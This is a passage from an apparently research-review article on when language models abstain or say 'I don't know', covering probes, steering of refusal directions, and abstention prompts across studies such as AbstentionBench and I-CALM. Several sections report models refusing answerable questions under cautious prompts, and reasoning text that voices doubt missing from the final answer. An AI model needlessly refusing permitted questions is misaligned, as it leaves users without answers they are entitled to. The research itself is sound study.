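They applied the tests to the two published features and to a simpler representation, the average hidden state for unknown entities minus the average for known ones. This direction is called "dense" because it doesn't come from a sparse autoencoder. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, abstained on 299 of 400 questions about unknown entities and 120 of 400 about known ones, a difference of 179. Installation raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, which is 160/179 of the difference, or 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, which is 12/179, or 0.07.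 For rescue, the early change lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, or 0.26.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
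| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row is a check that the tests can succeed. It concerns a set of 147 features that a very small model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, and all three scores are high. (The scores for installation and rescue fell to 0.80 and 0.56 when Che and Li used another method of writing the values into the model.)

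Changing the published entity features produced only a small part of the difference in abstention, and none of their four scores is clearly above zero. With 148 pairs, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that feature could still account for as much as a third of the difference.

In Llama, setting the dense direction to its value for an unknown entity nearly produces the usual rate of abstention, but the model abstains almost as often when that value is removed. In Gemma, removing the value eliminates more than half of the difference in abstention, but supplying it alone produces much less of it.

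Che and Li tested the known-entity feature by comparing questions that used a common or a rare name for the same entity. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name (such as "Battlefield Play4Free") than with the rare alias ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The useful information was therefore present at that token, but outside the feature that researchers had associated with it.

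### Whether different kinds of abstention share a direction

A model may decline to answer because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, or because the request is harmful. If all three kinds of refusal depend on one internal direction, strengthening that direction will also make the model decline requests it should accept.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the three in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of questions that differ only in whether there is a reason to abstain. For missing knowledge, for instance, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. For ambiguity, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the version. They computed the difference between the average hidden states for the two sides of 64 pairs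 of each kind, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's hidden states while the model answered 128 new pairs.

Adding a direction in the middle layers raised abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented entities. It could not raise abstention on harmful requests, because the model already declined all of them. Adding a direction also raised abstention on sound questions of all three kinds. Subtracting a direction reduced appropriate abstention, and random directions had no clear effect.

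Changing the direction for one kind of prompt also affected abstention on the other two kinds, except that the ambiguity direction affected questions about invented entities but not harmful requests. In one example, the model was unsure who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, the model named an actress who doesn't exist.

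The directions nevertheless overlapped little. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but larger than chance would typically produce. Itai and colleagues built the test pairs the same way as the pairs they used to find the directions, and did not test the directions on other kinds of material.

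Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap. In six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (three standard models and a retrained version of each), the cosine similarity between the missing-knowledge and safety directions peaked across layers at 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests identified questions beyond the model's knowledge with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on those questions identified harmful requests with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first triggers the refusal and the last layers then specify the reason. The shared component promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "sure".

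How the two groups chose their questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined the two problem questions and answered the two matched controls. Their directions therefore include the reason for declining, the decision to decline, and the states that lead to that decision. Itai and colleagues selected pairs by the content of the questions, regardless of how the model responded. If this explanation is right, ignorance and harmfulness start out as mostly separate signals and converge once the model is going to decline. That would also fit Du and Hu's cosine of 0.087 between impossibility and refusal, since their models usually answered the impossible questions. Neither group tested this explanation, and they used different models and compared layers in different ways.

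However, a small cosine is weak evidence that a signal goes unused. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that produces refusals, both built from the weights that turn hidden states into words. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places like "Norlandia". Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined to answer any of them and still answered questions about real entities. The tests were small, but they show that a model can act on the difference between real and invented entities even when these two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the information must reach the decision by a route that the cosine doesn't capture.

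### What "represented but not used" can mean

A model can ignore a feature and still use the same information from elsewhere in its hidden state. Galeone and colleagues built a second detector for Gemma by subtracting average hidden states. Both detectors separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. When many directions carry the same distinction, evidence that the model ignores one is only weak evidence that it ignores the others. Likewise, in the alias test, the known-entity feature contributed nothing to accuracy, although the full hidden state contributed almost everything.

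Redundancy also makes removal tests hard to interpret. If several components carry the same information, a model can lose one without changing its behaviour. Llama's dense direction partly fits this pattern, because installing it is nearly enough to produce the behaviour and removing it has little effect. But restoring one of several redundant components should also bring the behaviour back, and restoring the direction in Llama recovered only a quarter of the loss. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network may compensate for an edit, as other researchers have seen in ablation experiments, which would make the direction look less important than it is. Gemma's results are closer to what one would expect if several components were all needed, since removing one would then do a lot of damage while supplying one would achieve little.

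The signal may also be spread over many tokens and layers. Che and Li fitted a direction for refusal by comparing prompts that told Gemma to answer with prompts that told it to refuse. Setting this direction to zero at one token and one layer lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while deleting it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. A similar difference may explain why Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit greatly reduced abstention, while removing the same feature at one token had only a small effect. The weight edit is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses the feature, because it deletes the direction everywhere instead of giving it a value that occurs naturally.

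For these reasons, it is safest to call only a particular component at one place in the network "unused". A claim about the whole model requires comparing its behaviour with the information available in its hidden states. In Che and Li's matched questions, Gemma abstained on 58% of questions about unknown entities and 30% of those about known ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.7. Llama abstained on 75% and 30%, which gives about 1.2. So recognition already affects, to some extent, whether both models answer. Gemma's known-entity feature alone has an AUROC of 0.87, equivalent to a *d′* of about 1.6. The two *d′* values for Gemma come from different sets of entities, and abstaining on a "known" entity is sometimes correct, but the difference suggests that Gemma uses only part of the information.

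An abstention instruction would therefore only have to give more weight to a signal that already has some influence, rather than switch on a dormant feature. It could also bypass the signal and act directly on the decision to decline, which would shift only the criterion. Che and Li's refusal direction shows that this is possible. Setting it, at a single token, to its average value when the prompt says to refuse raised refusals by 29 percentage points, whereas setting the unknown-entity feature to a high natural value had raised abstention by only 1.5 points. The two edits were at different tokens and the researchers counted different kinds of refusal, so the sizes of the effects aren't strictly comparable.

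## How large the gap is, and what else could explain it

Without an instruction to abstain, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions in the LessWrong experiment. The probe's 97.4% accuracy on answerability corresponds to a *d′* of nearly 4, while the *d′* for the model's behaviour was roughly zero. Taken at face value, this gap is about as large as it could be.

The experiment used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions that mixes ordinary trivia with questions that are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. It recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and fitted one probe per layer. Probe accuracy levelled off around layer 15 of 32. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, labelled each reply as an abstention or not, and a human checked only 15 of those labels. The experiment did not test the effect of changing the hidden states, so the result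 is a correlation, and it comes from a single model.

Llama was slightly more likely to answer unanswerable questions when its internal representations marked them more strongly as unanswerable, the opposite of the expected pattern. On a scale where answerable questions averaged about +1.5, the unanswerable questions it answered averaged −1.82 and those it declined averaged −1.47. The difference is only a third of a standard deviation, but with 1,032 questions it is unlikely to be chance.

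Llama answered 75.6% of the unanswerable questions, but some of those answers were probably not failures. As Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, SelfAware counts "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, regardless of who is answering. A model that offers a view on happiness hasn't hallucinated. Such questions may also be the least like trivia, which would put them at the far end of the scale.

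### Unfamiliar names and hidden answers

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) looked for a milder form of caution than abstention. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers assert only what they have grounds for. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can give a vaguer answer, such as "Australia" or "his hometown". The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", and on versions with an invented name. In the samples they checked, the real names typically occurred at least a hundred times in Pythia's training text, and the invented ones hardly ever occurred.

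In models above 2 billion parameters, a probe at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. Yet the models' completions were overwhelmingly specific for both. The researchers also wrote vague but true completions and compared how probable the models found these and specific ones. The larger models still assigned higher probability to the specific completions, while the smallest assigned higher probability to the vague ones.

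These are base models, however, which only continue text. A sentence that begins "X was born in" usually continues with a place, so naming one is a good prediction even when X is unfamiliar. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same when it continued plain text about the unknown Michael Batkin, but it declined when his name came up in a conversation. The Pythia result shows that recognising a name doesn't by itself make a model cautious, but not that a model trained as an assistant would fail to abstain.

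A model may also have information about the right answer and give a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by ranking. They take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question and let a scoring method *S* rate both:

*K = (pairs in which S rates the correct answer higher) / (all pairs)*.

A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it uses hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external one.

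When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B put most of its probability on "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer had the higher probability of being generated in three pairs, the higher P(True) in five, and the higher probe score in all eight.

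The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama 3 8B. For 7 to 9% of the questions, depending on the criterion, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An abstention instruction could at best turn the wrong answers to these questions into "I don't know".

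The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from labelled answers and the external scores had no training. The researchers also tried only three external scores, so a better one might narrow the gap.

### What the wording gives away

A probe may pick up which topics or types of question are hard instead of what the model knows. Seo and colleagues call such cues shortcuts.

Shortcuts like these explain much of the Llama result. Wagner compared SelfAware with CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unanswerable questions in SelfAware and false assumptions in CREPE, across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

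| What the score is based on | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question only | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |

In CREPE, the sound and faulty questions come from the same source, so the words alone do little to distinguish them, but the hidden state still adds some information. For Llama 3.1 8B, which challenged none of the false assumptions by default, the probe's *d′* was about a quarter of its value on SelfAware (0.87 against 3.3). Some of the drop probably reflects a harder task, and Wagner counted only explicit challenges, so he could have missed corrections made within ordinary answers. The same model still shows a gap, though a far smaller one than one would expect from the 97.4% figure. The vocabulary of SelfAware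 is also unlikely to explain why probes trained on it scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE.

This objection applies less to the other gaps. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all the candidate answers belong to the same question, so its wording can't favour one over another. Srinivas and colleagues had a language model invent names with backgrounds similar to those of the real ones, although a probe could still have detected traces of that model's style.

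Du and Hu matched each impossible question with a possible one, so topic and format can't distinguish the two. Some of the impossible questions can be identified from a single symbol, as in division by zero, but a model has to notice that symbol to recognize that the question is impossible. The models they tested also seem to have used part of the signal, because the direction for impossibility had an average cosine of 0.40 with the direction that separates replies acknowledging the problem from replies that just answer.

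It is harder to tell from hidden states whether an answer will be *right*. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. The first used the words of the question, and the second used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the topic to those features, and the fourth also added Kazei's label for the question's expected difficulty. On ConfabQA, Kazei's set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of the four by 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. The margin was 3.0 points on questions from before the model's training cutoff and negative on obscure questions. All three differences were within the noise.

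On balanced samples from two public trivia sets, the models differed sharply:

| Model | Probe's margin on PopQA (points) | Probe's margin on TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not run |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Model size doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training in which Meta taught the models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly. When Kazei left out the declined questions, the Llama probe's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points, so the probe wasn't merely detecting refusals.

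Llama, which had a strong correctness signal, already abstained on 62.9% of the PopQA questions. Qwen3-1.7B abstained on only 1.7%, but it had little signal to use. With so few models, this may not be a general pattern, but combining Llama's probe results with Qwen's behaviour would greatly overestimate the gap. *FactCheckmate* (2024) reports a case where question wording explained almost nothing. A classifier that saw only the questions was right about 50% of the time, compared with more than 70% for one that used hidden states.

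The wording objection is limited because the model also reads the question, so it has access to any cue that a word-counting classifier can use. A model that abstained more often on its weak topics would make fewer errors, whether or not that counts as knowing what it knows.

### A misplaced threshold

Information can reach a model's output and still not change the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. The model answered YES every time, although only half of them did. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

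The researchers then looked at the margin, the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. When forced to choose, a model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margins ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 margins were positive. Replacing zero with one fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 above the margin's, so hidden states added almost nothing to what the output already contained.

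In signal-detection terms, the model's criterion was so extreme that its answers didn't reveal how well it could discriminate. Four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it. Accuracy rose to 82%, although the AUROC of the margins barely changed (0.880 to 0.893). An abstention instruction could have the same effect on a model that never abstains. The model's replies would start to separate known from unknown questions even if the instruction moved only the criterion.

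Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is of this kind, but their evidence comes from artificial logic and navigation tasks. A misplaced threshold can't explain the LessWrong result, because Llama abstained on about a quarter of each kind of question, often enough that any ability to tell them apart would have shown. It can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap either, because ranking two answers to the same question doesn't involve a threshold.

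Wagner's results are a less certain case. The models' confidence in their answers was nearly useless on CREPE at any threshold. But Wagner didn't measure how close each model came to opening its reply with a correction, which is the nearest equivalent of the YES–NO margin. The Pythia result is the most open to another explanation, because a constant preference for specific wording could outweigh some real caution about invented names.

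Villuri and colleagues also tested free-form answers, where models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, mostly because the models failed by writing fragments. The candidate answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which leave less room for such cues, but the correct answers that the researchers added by hand came from a database and may have differed in form from the sampled ones.

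### Opening words and the knowledge behind them

A signal that clearly affects abstention may still control less than it appears to. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would decline a question or make up an answer, using only questions the model didn't get right. The probe beat the best text-only classifier by 7.4 points. The words most closely tied to the probe's direction were all versions of "as", because the model's refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff".

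Kazei then pushed the hidden state along this direction once, at the last token of the prompt. On 30 questions that the model had answered with made-up information, the strongest push made every reply open like a refusal, but only 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. When Kazei supplied the opening words directly, without changing the hidden state, the model refused at about the same rate.

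A push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. The direction seems to set how the reply opens, and the rest depends on whether the model has the fact. A late-layer probe for refusal may therefore detect the first word of the reply more than doubt about the answer. Other models may differ. In Gemma 2 2B, a very large push produced refusals 87% of the time, but pushes of a more natural size did so only 30 to 40% of the time.

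The refusals also followed a cue in the question, which was whether it concerned recent events. All 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions that ConfabQA classes as being about events after the training cutoff. The model declined none of the older questions, though it got 156 of them wrong. Llama 3.2 3B declined 475 of the 488 recent questions and got one right. A rule of declining anything recent would produce almost the same result, so Llama's refusals may not reflect caution.

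### Recall and truth

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong despite having information about Obama. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's hidden states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly reflect whether its answer is true.

Researchers collected 8,787 wrong completions from Llama 3 8B. For each one, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it drew on a familiar link such as the one between Obama and Chicago. They called the other errors unassociated.

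A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but only 0.69 for associated errors. Training the model to decline also worked less well for associated errors. The model declined 82% of new unassociated errors after training on that type, but only 33% of new associated errors after training on those.

The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. The hidden state's score of 0.69 on associated errors is also above chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.49 on these errors and 0.86 on unassociated ones, so the hidden state's advantage was larger for associated errors. The hidden state seems to carry some information about truth where the model's output shows none, but the signal is weak.

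Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones.

This objection doesn't apply to the gaps for invented names and unanswerable questions, since neither requires a signal of truth. A model that recalls nothing about a person already has a good reason not to name a birthplace. The objection applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. Its wrong candidates were sampled from the models themselves, so they should include wrong answers the models associate with the question, such as "BMW" for the B58, and the probe still ranked answers better than the output did. But the probe could score well overall and still do poorly on errors of this kind. An instruction that made a model act on such a signal would catch many invented details about obscure people, but the model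 could still be confident that Obama was born in Chicago.

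## What happens when a prompt permits or encourages "I don't know"

The simplest abstention instruction only gives permission, as in one prompt from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026): "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'." Another approach is to add "Unknown" to the list of allowed answers. A cautious system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) may go further. The one in *Dr. No* (2026), for questions about images, includes "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer." Researchers can also supply worked examples, some of which show the model declining. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), these examples give "UNANSWERED" as the reply. A prompt can also appeal to honesty. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

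None of this wording specifies how unsure a model has to be before it declines. To test whether a model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong, a researcher needs to know what it would have answered. The researcher can ask for a best guess after every "I don't know", or ask the same questions without the instruction and compare the responses.

### Cautious system prompts and unanswerable questions

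Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions cover six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context leaves out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine
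- the user's intention is unclear.

A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, or correcting the premise. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Without special instructions, average recall was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B, 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size made little difference, since the 405B version of Llama 3.1 scored only 0.68.

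The researchers then tried a long system prompt that told models not to guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was "nonsensical, underspecified or makes incorrect assumptions". Recall rose in both standard and reasoning models, though the paper shows the gain only in a plot. Precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, did not fall significantly.

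Stable precision is weaker evidence of better discrimination than it seems, because precision can fall only slightly when a prompt merely makes a model more willing to abstain. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 60% of those and 3% of the rest, so its precision is 95%. If a prompt only lowered the model's criterion for abstaining until recall reached 80%, the model would abstain on about 10% of the answerable questions, and precision would still be 89%. The prompt also describes several of the benchmark's scenarios, so models may have matched questions to those descriptions without drawing more on their own uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves doubt that the prompt fixes the models' difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

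*AbstentionBench* can't show whether models abstained on the questions they would have gotten wrong. It counts any direct answer to an unanswerable question as a failure, and when models abstained on answerable questions, it did not ask for the answers they had withheld.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long chains of thought before answering, reduced abstention. Abstention recall was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B but 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. It was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B but 0.46 for DeepSeek's reasoning version of that model. The average drop was 24 percentage points, and recall also fell in mathematics and science. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, did better, scoring 0.66. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

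One question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down, but left out the ladder's length. The s1.1 model's reasoning identified the omission and tried several possible lengths, but the model still chose one of the four answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern. It also reports that models were less likely to say "I don't know" partway through their reasoning when they went on to answer than when they abstained. Some of these failures may therefore begin with a weaker uncertainty signal.

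### Stronger wording and worked examples

An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), shows how differently two models can respond to the same instruction. The researchers built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions that each include an "I Don't Know/None of the above" option. In half of the questions, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, which made this option correct. An "abstain clause" warned the model about the consequences of wrong answers, and an "extreme" version added emotional pressure.

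The table gives results for 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU collection. The abstention rates on answerable questions and the *d′* values follow from the published figures.

| Model and prompt | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained on answerable | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no clause | 26.0% | 2.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, abstain clause | 38.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, clause and five examples | 39.8% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
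| Mistral 7B, no clause | 18.6% | 9.2% | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, abstain clause | 71.4% | 57.0% | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, clause and five examples | 46.6% | 16.6% | 0.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo was slightly better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions with the milder clause, although the rise in *d′* is small enough to be chance. Mistral 7B abstained far more often on both kinds of question but was no better at telling them apart. With the extreme clause, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose further, to 44.2%, but Mistral 7B abstained on only 30% of them, less than half its rate with the milder clause. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 1.6% of unanswerable questions with the extreme clause and 9.2% with the milder one.

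With worked examples, Mistral abstained on fewer unanswerable questions, so Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly hurt it. But its needless abstentions fell even more, and *d′* roughly doubled. The examples may have helped by showing the model how to use the last option. Examples can also shift the criterion. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* varies the share of examples that show a refusal, along with the strength of the encouragement, in order to control a model's overall tendency to refuse.

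Madhusudhan and colleagues did not ask models to guess after abstaining, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how many abstentions replaced correct answers. On answerable questions, the clause increased Mistral's abstentions by 48 percentage points and cut its correct answers by 20 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 42% of the new abstentions replaced correct answers. Abstaining at random would have given about 51%, so the new abstentions replaced errors only slightly more often than chance. The unanswerable half of the test is weaker evidence, because a model that is certain all the listed answers are wrong will also choose "none of the above".

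Abstention prompts have a similar effect on models that process images. *Dr. No* calls abstention prompting a "coarse global control" because it increased refusals on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The paper treats refusals on answerable questions as unnecessary, though the model might have got some of those questions wrong.

### Confidence, payoffs and principles

Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess in the same reply as every "I don't know", which lets them answer the question directly. In their method, I-CALM, the model states its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1, the prompt lists payoffs, and a system prompt sets out five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. In the main version, the payoffs are +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". They appear only in the prompt and play no part in training.

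The main tests used PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that includes many obscure facts. The table shows the results reported for GPT-5 mini, but the paper's appendix gives the identifier for GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which model the researchers tested. The *d′* values, and the two abstention rates for the versions without payoffs or confidence, are calculated from the published figures.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Abstained on would-be errors | Abstained on would-be correct answers | d′ |
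|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention instruction | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% | 1.2 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 39% | 6% | 1.3 |
| I-CALM without confidence | 25% | 26% | 88% | 58% | 1.0 |
| I-CALM without principles | 69% | 42% | 48% | 10% | 1.2 |

In every row, the model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong than on questions it would have got right. Bare permission to abstain gave the lowest error rate among answered questions, but the model also abstained on more than half of the questions it would have got right.

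Zong and colleagues score each prompt by subtracting the fifth column from the fourth. The full method scores 0.44. The score falls to 0.33 without the payoffs, 0.30 without the confidence request and 0.38 without the principles. They conclude that all three components contribute and that the reward for abstaining has the strongest effect. However, the score depends on how often a model abstains as well as on how well it discriminates. Removing the payoffs or the principles left *d′* almost unchanged, which suggests that these two components mainly lowered the criterion. Removing the confidence request was the only change that made discrimination worse. The principles may improve discrimination a little, since they raised average *d′* from 1.2 to 1.4 across the study's eight payoff schemes.

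GPT-5 mini's choices to answer or abstain did not follow the expected payoffs. With probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats a reward of 0.4 for abstaining only when *p* is above 0.7. Raising that reward from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and steadily reduce coverage, but at rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, coverage was 59%, 56%, 59% and 61%. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 also had almost no effect. A reward of 40 for abstaining increased abstention, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, even though answering could never earn more than 1.

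Other models responded differently. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered about 70% of the questions both with bare permission to say "I don't know" and with I-CALM. I-CALM raised its *d′* from 0.9 to 1.2, so the improvement did not come from abstaining more. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions with permission alone and 45% with I-CALM, which gave it a *d′* of about 1.3. For both models, adding the principles improved the researchers' score more than any other step.

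The Llama result may be too favourable. Its error rate over all questions, including guesses after abstentions, was 69% without an abstention instruction and 73% with I-CALM. The model may have guessed carelessly after saying "I don't know", which would make correct abstentions look more common than they were. If careless guessing caused the whole increase in errors, *d′* would be about 1.0. That is still better than the 0.7 from asking for confidence without the other components and withholding the least confident answers.

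I-CALM's benefits also depend on the questions. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini still answered 74% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of factual questions. Of those answers, 87% were wrong, the same error rate as with no abstention instruction.

### An extra option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that an "Unknown" option makes models abstain on questions they can answer. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. They first offered only "True" and "False", then added "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy over all questions fell by 19.8 percentage points.

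Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues infer that the extra option itself triggers abstention, whatever its label. But the models were still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or "undetermined", so they could reasonably take the random word as the label for the third answer. The experiment shows that the label's wording hardly matters, but it doesn't show that any extra option would have this effect.

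The same option lowered accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by only 1.2 points. *Second Guess* (2026) instead compares a model's answers to such questions with and without an "I don't know" option, and treats any change as a sign of uncertainty, even if the model switches from one substantive answer to another.

Ling and colleagues tested whether the models could have solved the problems they declined by continuing each conversation and demanding "True" or "False". The models were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model can solve a share *α* of these problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *α* + (1 − *α*)/2, which gives *α* = 0.32. So the models could apparently solve about a third of the problems they had declined. This may overestimate what they could solve when they abstained, because the researchers also urged them in the follow-up to "pay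 more attention" and told them that the problem could be solved.

The abstentions were still quite selective. Adding the option reduced right answers from 79.4% to 59.5% of problems and wrong answers from 20.6% to 6.0%. If the option only turned answers into abstentions, the models abstained on 71% of their would-be errors and 25% of their would-be correct answers, a *d′* of about 1.2. Accuracy on answered problems rose from 79% to 91%. The option removed about 20 right answers for every 15 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a third more harm than a right answer does good.

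"Unknown" is also ambiguous in these problems, because it can mean either that the model can't work out the answer or that the facts don't settle the question. When asked, the models gave the second reason for at least 94.6% of their abstentions, though Ren and colleagues found that models distinguish the two poorly. On similar problems where the facts really didn't settle the question, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. The researchers used privately hosted copies of the three models that they say performed very differently from the public versions, so the results may not carry over to the public versions.

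Ling and colleagues propose that the models compute the correct answer and that the last layers then override it. Their evidence comes from applying a "logit lens" to a different model, the open Olmo-3-7B. This method applies the model's final output step to each layer's hidden state to see which word scores highest there. Adding the option raised the score for "Unknown" sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version trained on example replies to follow instructions.

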